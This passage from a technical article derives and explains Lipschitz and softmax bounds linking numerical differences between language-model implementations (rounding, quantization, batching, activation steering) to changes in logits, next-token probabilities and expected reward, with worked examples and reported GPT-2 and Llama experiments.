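# Lipschitz bounds from numerical perturbations of a network to its behaviour and its expected reward

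## What the chain of bounds connects

A large language model consists of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with a piece of text. The procedure produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Two programs that run this procedure on identical weights and text usually return slightly different logits. Suppose that program A's answers to a set of exam questions earn 70 points out of 100 on average, and that program B runs the same weights with less precise arithmetic. How many points can program B lose because of the numerical difference alone?

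The question comes up whenever a developer tests a model in one setting and releases it in another. According to Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, training programs usually use high-precision sums and fixed input shapes, while serving programs use low-precision arithmetic and group users' requests into batches whose size varies with traffic. An implementation is the combination of program, number format, hardware and batch that runs a given set of weights (Wu and Xu call it a kernel). One saved model has many implementations, and each behaves like a slightly different model.

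Running the exam on both programs would show how many points are lost on that exam. A chain of inequalities is meant to limit the lost points based on the size of the numerical difference, for any questions and any grader. The limit therefore has to cover the worst case.

### Why the numbers differ

Computers store most fractions in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. Some bits hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and others hold the mantissa, which sets how finely the format separates neighbouring values. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the two common 16-bit formats in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. FP16 has more mantissa bits and therefore finer steps, but its largest value is only about 66,000. BF16 has the far larger range of the 32-bit format FP32, with much coarser steps.

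| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Next number above 1 | Unit roundoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.00000012 | 2^-24, about 0.00000006 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.000977 | 2^-11, about 0.0005 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | 2^-8, about 0.004 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 1.125 | 2^-4, about 0.06 |

The unit roundoff, u, is the largest relative error that rounding to the nearest available number can cause. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, write the stored value of x as fl(x) = x(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ u as long as x stays within the format's range. For example, 1.003 becomes about 1.0029 in FP16 and exactly 1 in BF16.

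Rounding also happens after every addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the step from 1 to 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0, because 0.0016 is less than half a step, and adding 0.0027 then leaves the total at 1.0 for the same reason. In FP32 both orders give the same bits for these three numbers, but the order does change the result for some other triples.

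Errors of this kind grow with the number of terms and with the amount of cancellation between them. Budzinskiy and colleagues quote the standard worst-case result that adding d numbers one after another gives an error of at most roughly (d − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values. That sum can be far larger than the answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. The worst-case result also requires d times u to stay below 1. In BF16 this fails at 256 terms, and a language model routinely adds thousands, so the hardware usually keeps running totals in a finer format and rounds to BF16 only at the end.

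Different implementations add in different orders because graphics processors (GPUs) split a long sum among many cores, and the best split depends on the job. In a test that Thinking Machines describe, the same row of a matrix product differed by as much as 1,669 depending on whether the GPU computed it alone or with 2,047 other rows. The individual products in that test reach a million in size and largely cancel, so it is an extreme example. Repeating either calculation gives identical bits every time, but a user of a busy server still sees variation because the number of other requests in the batch changes.

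Hardware has a similar effect. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) searched for the fastest matrix-multiplication settings on three NVIDIA GPU models and found the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. They also tested ordinary library multiplication in FP32 on seven cases, and none gave identical bits on all three GPUs, though the largest difference was about five millionths of the output's scale.

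Even when the order is fixed, the programmer can choose when to round. Wu and Xu compare two mathematically equivalent versions of attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different positions in the text. One version rounds an intermediate matrix to the working format, and the other keeps it in FP32 until the end.

Quantization, which means converting a model's weights to a coarser format to save memory and time, adds a different kind of error. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, note that the BF16 values near a weight w lie about |w|/128 apart. Rounding to BF16 turns a weight of 0.1 into roughly 0.1001. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and rounding turns W into W + E, then the layer's output changes by Ex. The next layer then receives a slightly different activation, the vector of numbers passed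 between layers. E is the same for every token the model generates, so its effects may not average out over a long answer the way errors that vary from step to step might.

Researchers also change activations on purpose. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines activation steering as adding a chosen vector to the activations at one layer while keeping the weights fixed, so that the remaining layers process the altered activations. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting groups of examples. It is typically much larger than a rounding error, and its direction is meant to change behaviour. A bound that depends only on the size of a perturbation applies to both in the same way, so steering is a demanding test of any such bound.

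### From logits to a policy and its reward

A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. If z_v is the logit of token v and T is a positive number called the temperature, then token v gets probability

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / (sum over all tokens u of exp(z_u / T)).

If a vocabulary has two tokens and program A computes logits of 10.405 and 10.000 for them, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.6 and 0.4. At temperature 0.5 they are about 0.69 and 0.31, because a lower temperature widens the gap between the logits and so favours the more likely token. If program B instead computes logits of 10.301 and 10.100, the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.55 and 0.45.

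The logit difference ε is the vector of program B's logits minus program A's, here (−0.104, +0.100). Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so only the spread of ε can affect behaviour. Wu and Xu measure this spread by the span, the largest entry of ε minus the smallest, which is 0.204 here. The span is never more than twice the largest absolute entry.

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each next token in each context. A language model at a fixed temperature is a policy, and each of its implementations is a policy in its own right. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A reward is a number that a grader assigns to a response, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is the average reward over all possible responses,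 weighted by how likely the policy is to produce each. With rewards of 0 and 1, it is the probability of a correct answer.

Qi and colleagues represent the training and serving versions of a model as two policies with the same weights, and point out that the weights that maximize expected reward under one may not maximize it under the other. The inequalities limit how much the expected reward can change, but they don't determine whether it rises or falls, so program B might score higher than program A.

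### How much a function can magnify a difference

The Lipschitz constant of a function f, written K, is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖

holds for all inputs x and y, where the double bars denote the size of a vector. The function f(x) = 3x has K = 3: the inputs 2 and 2.1 differ by 0.1, and the outputs 6 and 6.3 differ by 0.3.

Feeding one function's output into another multiplies their constants. If g has constant 2, the gap of 0.3 can grow to at most 0.6, which is 2 × 3 × 0.1. The general proof takes one line, given here as in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026):

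‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ K_g ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K_g K_f ‖x − y‖.

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each applied to the output of the one before. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, therefore bounds the Lipschitz constant of a simple network by the product of its layers' constants. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also add each block's output back to its input. For this case, *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) uses the rule that the constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants. For example, adding a block with constant 0.5 to its input gives a constant of at most 1.5.

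The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound, and it can be loose. For example, if one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and divides the second by 10, and the next layer does the reverse, each has constant 10 and the product is 100. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

A Lipschitz constant can be global, holding for all inputs, or local, holding only for inputs near a given point. The function x² has no global constant because its slope grows without limit, but near x = 1 it magnifies small differences by about 2. For a function with many inputs and outputs, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian, the matrix of all its partial derivatives at a point. The size of the Jacobian is the local Lipschitz constant at that point. Budzinskiy and colleagues base their analysis of transformers on local constants.

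The size of a vector can also mean different things. The Euclidean norm is the ordinary length, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute entry. The model that Wu and Xu study has 152,064 logits. If each one moved up or down by 0.1, the change would have a maximum norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of about 39. A constant derived for one norm must therefore be converted before it is used in an inequality stated for the other.

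### How far apart two distributions are

Program A gave the two tokens probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and program B gave them 0.55 and 0.45. The total-variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is ½(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, and it lies between 0 and 1.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the first distribution:

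0.6 ln(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.0051.

Swapping the two distributions changes the KL slightly, to about 0.00515, so the order needs stating. KL has no upper limit. For small differences it scales roughly with the square of TV, so a KL that looks negligible can correspond to a shift in probability of several percentage points.

Pinsker's inequality says that TV is at most the square root of half the KL. In the example, this bound is √(0.0051/2) ≈ 0.0505, barely above the true TV of 0.05. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that the inequality becomes vacuous once KL reaches 2, because the bound is then at least 1 and TV can never exceed 1. The same paper lists the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality as an alternative, which bounds TV by √(1 − exp(−KL)). This bound is 0.93 at a KL of 2, but 0.071 in the example, so Pinsker's is tighter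 when two distributions are close.

### The four premises

With these definitions, four steps connect a numerical perturbation to lost exam points. Each step is a claim that holds under its own assumptions.

1. **Activations to logits.** If a perturbation changes the activations by at most some amount, the logits change by at most K times that amount. This needs a finite K that covers the activations the model actually produces, in matching norms. Rounding disturbs every layer, so K must be known for perturbations that enter at any depth, and their separate effects add.
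2. **Logits to next-token probabilities.** If the span of ε is small compared with the temperature, program A's and program B's next-token distributions are close in TV and KL. This assumes that both programs sample from the full softmax distribution at a temperature above zero.
3. **One token to a whole response.** If the two distributions are close at every token, the distributions over complete responses of n tokens are close too, with a limit that loosens as n grows. The closeness has to hold in every context the model might reach while it writes, and a test on prompts alone checks only the starting points.
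4. **Probabilities to expected reward.** If the two distributions over responses are close in TV, the expected rewards are close. This requires a reward with a known range and one grader for both programs.

Wu and Xu prove versions of the second and fourth premises for a single generated token. They start from the logits, which anyone with both programs can measure directly without using the first premise. The first premise matters to a developer who wants a guarantee before program B exists, or who knows the size of an activation edit and wants to predict its effect.

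Joining the steps multiplies their factors, and any slack multiplies too. If each of the four steps overstated the true effect by a factor of ten, the final limit would be ten thousand times too large. On the exam, program B could lose a hundredth of a point while the limit guaranteed only that it would lose no more than 100 points, which was already known. Each premise therefore needs two checks, first whether it is true under its stated assumptions and then how far its limit exceeds the real change.

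## From a change in activations to a change in logits

A transformer ends with a single matrix multiplication, so a change in its last activation is the easy case. For the position whose next token it predicts, the network produces a vector h, the final hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix W with one row per token of the vocabulary. The logit of token v is the dot product of row w_v with h. If a perturbation changes h by Δh, the logit changes by w_v · Δh, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

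|change in the logit of v| ≤ ‖w_v‖ ‖Δh‖.

If the row has length 3 and Δh has length 0.1, the logit changes by at most 0.3. This bound holds without any assumption about the rest of the network, and the logit changes by exactly this amount when Δh is parallel to the row.

Only the span of the logit difference can alter probabilities, however, and the span is often much smaller than the individual changes. The gap between the logits of tokens u and v changes by (w_u − w_v) · Δh, so the span of ε is at most ‖Δh‖ times the largest distance between any two rows of W. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with rows (3, 0) and (3, 0.4). The change Δh = (0.1, 0) raises both logits by 0.3 and does not change the probabilities. Among changes of length 0.1, those along the second coordinate shift the gap most, by 0.04. Bounding each logit's change separately would only limit the shift in the gap to about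 0.6.

Most models also normalize the last activation before multiplying it by W. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its length and multiplies each entry by a learned number, the gain. Budzinskiy and colleagues derive the Jacobian of RMSNorm, whose norm is at most the largest gain divided by the length of the vector. If the vector has length 640 and the gain is 64, a change of length 0.1 shrinks to at most 0.01. An error of a given size changes the output less when the vector is longer, which also matters in earlier layers.

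### Errors that start earlier

Each layer of a transformer contains two residual blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. A residual block takes an activation x and returns x + f(x). The vector x, to which each block adds f(x), is called the residual stream. If x carries a small error E, the block's output carries an error of approximately E + JE, where J is the Jacobian of f at x. If ρ is the spectral norm of J, the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector, then the length of the outgoing error is at most about (1 + ρ)‖E‖.

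Rounding adds fresh errors in every block as well, so errors of different ages travel through the network together. Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, sums them in Theorem 3. Write X_L for the exact final hidden state of a network with L blocks and u for the unit roundoff. Then

‖error in X_L‖ / ‖X_L‖ ≤ u × sum over ℓ of [ (M_ℓ / ‖X_L‖) × (1 + ρ_{ℓ+1}) × … × (1 + ρ_L) ] + terms of order u².

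M_ℓ is the size of the error that block ℓ itself introduces, in units of u. It has one part for attention, one for normalization and one for everything else. ρ_ℓ is the spectral norm of the Jacobian of block ℓ at the activation the block receives, so it varies with the input.

Suppose three blocks have ρ equal to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and each makes an error of 0.001. The first block's error passes through the other two and can grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. The second block's error can grow by a factor of 1.1, and the third block's error does not grow. The total error is at most 0.001 × (1.32 + 1.1 + 1) = 0.00342. The first block's ρ does not appear because its rounding error enters the stream after that block has amplified any incoming error.

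The formula is first-order, so it drops terms of order u². In BF16, u² is only about 0.000015, but the theorem does not bound its coefficient. The constants inside M_ℓ also depend on the hardware and the program. Baek estimates the formula's terms from quantities that are easy to observe during a run, and warns that the estimates are not certificates of the exact error.

### Why no single constant covers every input

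No single value of ρ holds for all inputs to the attention block. At each position, attention computes a score for every visible position, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and returns the weighted average of vectors called values. The score is the dot product of a query, which depends on the activation at the current position, and a key, which depends on the activation at the position being scored.

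Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs under any of the usual norms. They consider a position whose activation is zero, so that all its scores are zero and it attends equally to every position. If the activation moves slightly away from zero, the scores separate at a rate that depends on how widely the other activations are spread, and the output changes at a rate that grows with the variance of those activations.

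Suppose, for example, that three positions have activations 0, 10 and −10, and that the queries, keys and values all equal the activations. The first position gives each of the three a weight of one third, so its output is 0. Raising its activation to 0.001 changes the scores to roughly 0, 0.01 and −0.01 and the output to 0.067, which is 67 times the change in the input. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, the factor is about 6,700. It grows with the square of the spread, so no finite K works for all inputs.

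Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that is Lipschitz everywhere. It scores positions by the distance between query and key, and it requires queries and keys to share one matrix. Standard language models use dot products, so their attention has a finite Lipschitz constant only if the inputs are bounded. Normalization bounds them by placing each activation on an ellipsoid whose size depends only on the learned gains and offsets, so the activation's length never exceeds some radius R. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on inputs within that radius, but we still need to know how large the constant is and whether it grows with the length of the context.

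### What the bounds on attention depend on

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, answer for a single attention head, which is one of several parallel copies of the operation in a block. For the masked form in language models, where each position sees only itself and earlier positions, a context of m tokens gives

K ≤ √3 ‖V‖ × √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (m + 1) + m ).

V is the matrix that produces the values, and A combines the query and key matrices. The constant grows with the square root of the context length and roughly with the square of R. For the unmasked form, some inputs provably reach square-root growth at any length likely to occur in practice.

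On ordinary text the growth was slower. Castin and colleagues measured the local constant of attention layers in BERT (an older language model) and in a randomly initialized GPT-2, on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. The constant grew roughly with the fourth root of the length. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, it again grew with the square root. In a trained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than the square root, apparently because the size of the normalized activations varied with the length of the passage. In that case R also changes with the length, so the theorem still holds, but a developer can't extrapolate from short passages without checking R.

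Budzinskiy and colleagues reach a bound for one head that doesn't depend on the context length at all:

K ≤ ‖V‖ × (1 + s × B × R²).

B comes from the query and key matrices, and s, which is at most 1, measures how sensitive the softmax is at the current scores.

The two results are compatible because they use different measures of change. Castin and colleagues take the Euclidean length over all positions, while Budzinskiy and colleagues take the largest change at any one position. Suppose every position attends almost entirely to one token. If that token's value moves by 0.01, all m outputs move by about 0.01. The largest change at any position stays about the same, but the Euclidean length grows by a factor of about √m.

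The per-position measure is usually the right one for serving a model, because rounding disturbs every position and the next token depends only on the final hidden state at the last position. If each of 10,000 positions moves by 0.01, the Euclidean length of the input change is 1. A constant proportional to √10,000 then allows the output to change by 100 times some factor from the weights, and the inequality allows all of that change to fall on the last position. The per-position bound allows a change of only 0.01 times its own factor from the weights.

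The weights and R alone make for a pessimistic picture of softmax. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, put the actual attention weights into the bound:

‖J‖ ≤ ‖V‖ × ( ‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ × max over positions of c_i ).

P is the matrix of attention weights, X holds the activations, and c_i is the norm of the softmax Jacobian at position i. c_i is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights at that position. This bound reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the weight is split evenly between two tokens, and is about 0.029 when the weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Attention concentrated on one token is much less sensitive to changes in the attention scores than attention split between two, and trained language models often put most of the weight on a few tokens.

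On a large vision transformer with 196 image patches per input, this bound was tighter than that of Castin and colleagues in every head and layer, across 5,000 images. The result may not carry over to long documents, because the factor ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to the number of positions, faster than its square root. The bound also takes the maximum over positions, so a single position with split attention sets the value for the whole head.

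These local bounds each apply only near one input. They suit rounding errors, which are small, but a steering vector can change the activations enough to alter the attention weights and therefore the Lipschitz constant.

### Certifying one head at one step

Within a single head the same reasoning can produce a number that a server could check while it runs. Suppose the server stores keys and values in a coarse format to save memory, and keeps the query exact. Rounding changes key k_j by some Δk_j and value v_j by some Δv_j. The score for position j then changes by at most ‖q‖ ‖Δk_j‖ / √d, where q is the query and d its number of entries. Let η be the largest of these changes. The softmax constant from the largest score change to the summed weight changes is at most 1, so the weights change by at most η in total. The output of the head is a weighted average of the values, so

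‖change in output‖ ≤ η × (length of the longest value) + (largest ‖Δv_j‖).

With a query of length 10, key errors of at most 0.04 and d = 64, η is at most 0.05. If the values have length at most 5 and errors of at most 0.02, the output moves by at most 0.27. The server can record the errors when it rounds the keys and values, so every quantity on the right-hand side of the bound is available. A sharper softmax inequality replaces η with 2 tanh(η/2), but at η = 0.05 the two differ by only about one part in 5,000, and the sharper form is worth using only when η is near 1 or above.

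The inequality is a guaranteed bound for that head at that step, except that it leaves out rounding in the head's own arithmetic. Budzinskiy and colleagues give the extra terms for this rounding, one group for the matrix products and another for the sum inside softmax. That sum has one term per token of context, so its worst-case error grows with context length. They show that this growth matters little when attention is concentrated, because terms much smaller than the largest are too small to change the running total. For a context of a million tokens of which a hundred matter, with softmax in FP32, they estimate a relative error of about 140 unit roundoffs.

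We can infer little about the logits from a certificate for one head, though, because the head's output goes into the residual stream and all the later blocks act on it.

### How the factors compound

A model with 28 layers has 56 residual blocks. If each block has ρ = 0.5, a change in the input to the first block can grow by a factor of up to 1.5^56, or about 7 billion. If each block also makes a rounding error of the same size as that change, the combined effect of the rounding errors can reach about 15 billion times that size. At BF16 precision, this bound is too large to rule out any realistic change.

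The same 56 blocks are compatible with very different outcomes, because ρ records how far a block can stretch an error and says nothing about the direction in which the block's response points:

- If each response points the same way as the incoming error, the error grows by 1.5 each time and reaches the full 7 billion.
- If each response is perpendicular to the incoming error, the length grows by √1.25 each time, or about 500-fold over the whole network.
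- If each response points the opposite way, the error halves each time and all but disappears.

Multiplying the blocks' norms gives a bound that is reached only if an error in the direction one block amplifies most comes out in the direction the next block amplifies most, all the way through the network.

Growth of the residual stream also slows the compounding of errors. Later blocks normalize the stream before processing it, so an error of fixed size matters less when the stream's norm is larger. Budzinskiy and colleagues account for this in their error bound for a whole transformer. The bound grows exponentially with depth if the norm stays roughly constant, exponentially with the square root of depth if the norm grows with the square root of depth, and only as a power of depth if the norm grows in proportion to depth. That power depends on the size of the weights and can be large.

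### What happened on GPT-2

Budzinskiy and colleagues compared their bound with actual errors on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They ran the model in the usual FP32 on 100 passages of 1,024 tokens and treated an FP64 run as exact. The weight norms in the bound were large, 30 to 100 times larger in the trained model than in a randomly initialized copy. They call the resulting worst-case bound "practically vacuous".

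The measured errors grew far more slowly. In the random copy, growth was slower than exponential, as expected, and even slower than the formula predicted. In the trained model, it was exponential but slow. The analysis got one structural prediction right. Multiplying the matrices that write each block's output into the stream by a common factor left the pattern of relative error through the layers unchanged, except in the trained model between factors of 2 and 5, where the stream itself began to behave differently.

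Baek's sum was somewhat more useful for predicting the error than the worst-case bound was for limiting it. Baek ran the smallest GPT-2 model in BF16 and FP16, with FP32 as the reference, on passages of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens, using three random seeds for a total of 18 runs. The correlation between the predicted and the actual error averaged 0.370. Removing the factors (1 + ρ) for the later blocks lowered it to 0.206, and the factors helped in 17 of the 18 runs. Including how later blocks pass on an error therefore improves the prediction, but a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation between passages.

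The sum also roughly indicates which layers contribute most to the final error. Baek replaced one low-precision block at a time with its FP32 version and recorded how much the final error fell. The formula ranked the more harmful layer higher in 64 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

In another of Baek's experiments, a model trained in FP32 while an FP16 copy processed the same data, and a controller made small adjustments to the normalization in selected layers. Even when the controller chose the layers at random, the final hidden states ended up differing by about 0.13 percent of their length, which is less than three FP16 unit roundoffs after passing through the whole network. The largest difference during those runs averaged 0.85 percent, and choosing layers with the help of the formula reduced it to 0.31 percent.

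### Staircases at the scale of rounding

A Lipschitz constant describes the exact function that the weights define, which the program only approximates. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two differ when perturbations become extremely small. The experiments ran two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in FP32, on general-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA and harmful requests from AdvBench.

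For each prompt, they moved the input embedding (the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens) in tiny steps along a sensitive direction and recorded the final hidden state at each step. The slope is the change in the hidden state divided by the size of the step. For a smooth function, the slope would settle near the rate of change in that direction.

| Model | Prompts | Mean slope | Median slope | Largest change in hidden state | Mean margin |
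|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10 from AdvBench | 676,000 | 0 | 0.00029 | 0.620 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10 from TruthfulQA | 263,000 | 0 | 0.00034 | 0.977 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 from AdvBench | 3,780,000 | 0 | 0.00010 | 0.618 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 from TruthfulQA | 8,840,000 | 0 | 0.0146 | 0.535 |

The median slope is exactly zero and the mean is enormous. An FP32 number near 0.01 has its nearest neighbours about a billionth away, so a much smaller perturbation usually rounds back to the original number and the network's output doesn't change. Occasionally a perturbation rounds one entry to a neighbouring number instead, which changes later roundings and makes the hidden state jump. The graph of the output therefore looks like a staircase. Islam and colleagues call these slopes directional condition numbers and report values above a million. In the table, only Llama's averages exceed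 a million.

Such a large number comes from dividing a small jump by a far smaller step. The hidden state moved by at most 0.015 in every row, and by at most a few ten-thousandths in three of them. In those three rows, the mean margin and the smallest margin during the sweep agree to four digits, so the model's preferred token never came close to changing.

When the two highest logits are almost equal, however, a tiny change in the input can change the winning token. Islam and colleagues constructed such an input and moved it around a grid in steps of 10^-10. The winning token differed between about 16 percent of neighbouring pairs of grid points, and the grid contained hundreds of disconnected patches.

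A Lipschitz constant alone can't describe a staircase, since a jump over an arbitrarily short step has no finite slope. Adding a constant term repairs the inequality. Let f be the exact function, with local constant K, and suppose the program's output stays within r of f(x) for all inputs near x. If the input changes by δ, the triangle inequality gives

‖change in the program's output‖ ≤ K‖δ‖ + 2r.

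The term 2r is a rounding floor. It also explains the large slopes, because dividing the bound by ‖δ‖ gives K + 2r/‖δ‖, which grows as the step shrinks. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Islam and colleagues found that the exact Llama function stretches a small input change by a factor of at most about 615. If the floor is 0.0001, in line with the smallest changes in the table, the apparent slope can reach a million at a step of 10^-10, while at a step of 0.1 the floor adds only 0.001 to the 615. The two terms are equal at a step of about 1.6 × 10^-7.

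The paper's results fit this account. At a perturbation of 0.1, sensitive directions produced larger changes than insensitive ones, as the exact function predicts. At 10^-10, directions whose true sensitivities differ enormously behaved almost alike. A single measurement of the slope in the most sensitive direction gave more than 900, which is impossible for the exact function. Averaging over 10 runs with a little random noise brought it to about 600, and it stayed there with more runs. Averaging cancels much of the rounding error and leaves the true slope. The same regimes appeared at larger perturbations in BF16 and at smaller ones in FP64.

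The floor matters most when a developer compares two programs on the same tokens, because δ and K‖δ‖ are then zero. If program A stays within r_A of the exact function and program B within r_B, their outputs differ by at most r_A + r_B, and all of that difference comes from the floor. Baek, and separately Budzinskiy and colleagues, use layer-by-layer sums to try to calculate the floor from theory.

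### Deliberate edits to activations

A steering vector changes the activations by far more than the rounding floor, so K‖δ‖ is now the dominant term, and the direction of the edit matters as much as its length. For the France prompt, a change along the most sensitive direction was multiplied by 615, a change along the 50th by only 31, and a change along the last of the 4,096 directions had almost no effect. A bound based only on the edit's length must assume 615. A developer who knows the vector can instead calculate its first-order effect as the Jacobian times the vector, which takes computation comparable to an ordinary run of the model.

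For a small edit of strength α, the logit difference is proportional to α, and the KL divergence between the old and new next-token distributions grows with α². In the earlier two-token example, doubling the logit difference quadruples the KL from 0.0051 to 0.0204.

The growth can't continue forever in a model that normalizes its activations before each block and again at the end. Once α is very large, the edit is much larger than everything else in the residual stream, and normalization keeps little except the edit's direction. The logits then approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt, and the KL levels off. The bound K‖δ‖ keeps rising in proportion to α, so it is least informative for strong edits. If K was measured only locally, at the unedited activation, the bound may not even hold for them.

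### Measuring the logit difference

When both programs already exist, measuring the change in logits is better than bounding it. The developer runs both on the same context and computes the span of the logit difference. The result is exact and needs no Lipschitz constant, norm conversion or product over 56 blocks. The measurement takes one extra run per context and captures every source of error, including those that the theorems leave out, such as cached keys and values, which the analysis of Budzinskiy and colleagues omits.

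A measured span applies only to the context it was measured on. The next prompt can have a larger span than any of a thousand test prompts, and if a program's rounding depends on the batch, the same prompt can give a different span when it is run again. The developer should therefore record the whole distribution of spans, using contexts that include partly written answers and the batch sizes the server will use.

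Derived bounds are still useful in narrower cases. The row distances of W turn a known change in the final hidden state into a fairly tight limit on the span. A server can use a certificate for one head as a warning that its stored keys have become too coarse. Baek's sum can suggest which layers deserve higher precision, because the ranking of layers still holds even when the absolute numbers are far too large. For a whole network, the derived limit on the logits is too loose to use, so the span that enters the softmax should be measured.

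## From a change in logits to a change in next-token probabilities

Once a developer has measured the span of ε in some context, one lemma limits how far the next-token probabilities can move there. Call program A's distribution p and program B's distribution q, and write S for the span divided by the temperature, so S = span(ε)/T. Wu and Xu prove three inequalities:

- TV between p and q ≤ tanh(S/4) ≤ S/4
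- KL(p‖q) ≤ S²/8
- exp(−S) ≤ p(v)/q(v) ≤ exp(S) for every token v

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its argument when the argument is small, and levels off at 1 when it is large. The span is at most twice ‖ε‖∞, the largest absolute entry of ε, so TV is also at most ‖ε‖∞/(2T) and KL at most ‖ε‖∞²/(2T²). These inequalities hold for any vocabulary and for logit differences of any size, with no higher-order terms left out. Swapping the two programs only flips the sign of ε, so the KL bound holds in both directions.

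In the earlier two-token example, the span was 0.204 at temperature 1. The lemma therefore limits TV to 0.051, against a true value of 0.05, and KL to 0.0052, against a true value of 0.0051. It also limits the probability ratios to between 0.82 and 1.23, and they are 1.09 and 0.89. The limits on TV and KL are this tight because the example has only two tokens, with nearly equal probabilities. They can be looser for a language model, which has a much larger vocabulary and often strongly favours one token.

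### Following the probabilities along a straight line

The proof moves from program A's logits to program B's in a straight line and adds up the changes on the way. Let δ = ε/T, with smallest entry m and largest entry M, so that M − m = S. For t between 0 and 1, let p_t be the softmax of z/T + tδ, where z is the vector of program A's logits. Then p_0 is p and p_1 is q. The logarithm of p_t(v) is z_v/T + tδ_v minus a normalizing term that all tokens share, and differentiating it gives

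rate of change of p_t(v) = p_t(v) × (δ_v − μ_t),

where μ_t is the average of δ under p_t. A token gains probability when its logit rises by more than this average, and it gains in proportion to the probability it already has.

The absolute rates sum over all tokens to the mean absolute deviation of δ, the average distance of its entries from μ_t under p_t. Spreading values outwards without changing their mean never reduces their average distance from it, so the mean absolute deviation is largest when all the probability is on tokens whose entries are m or M. It is therefore at most 2(M − μ_t)(μ_t − m)/S. This bound is largest when μ_t is halfway between m and M, where it equals S/2. The absolute changes in probability between t = 0 and t = 1 therefore add up to at most S/2, and TV, which is half their sum, is at most S/4.

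Let D(t) be the KL divergence from p to p_t. It starts at 0 and grows at the rate μ_t − μ_0, and the average μ_t grows at a rate equal to the variance of δ under p_t. The entries of δ lie in an interval of width S, so their variance is at most S²/4 (Popoviciu's inequality), because no entry is further than S/2 from the midpoint and the mean squared distance from the mean is never more than that from the midpoint. So μ_t − μ_0 is at most tS²/4, and integrating this from 0 to 1 shows that D(1) is at most S²/8. Pinsker's inequality then gives TV ≤ √(S²/16) = S/4, the same bound as before.

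The ratio bound needs no calculus. For each token,

q(v)/p(v) = exp(δ_v) / (average of exp(δ) under p).

The numerator and the denominator both lie between exp(m) and exp(M), so their quotient lies between exp(−S) and exp(S), and so does its reciprocal.

### The exact worst case

The limit S/4 becomes vacuous once S reaches 4, although two softmax distributions always overlap and their TV is always below 1. To get the tanh form, Wu and Xu work with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Let G be the set of tokens whose probability rises between program A and program B. If G has total probability P under p and Q under q, then TV is exactly Q − P. Before normalization, the perturbation multiplies the weight of each token in G by at most exp(M) and the weight of every other token by at least exp(m). The odds of G therefore grow by a factor of at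 most exp(S):

Q/(1 − Q) ≤ exp(S) × P/(1 − P).

The log-odds therefore rise by at most S. Probability changes fastest with the log-odds when they are zero, so a rise of S changes the probability most when the log-odds go from −S/2 to S/2. In that case P = 1/(1 + exp(S/2)), Q = 1 − P, and Q − P = tanh(S/4).

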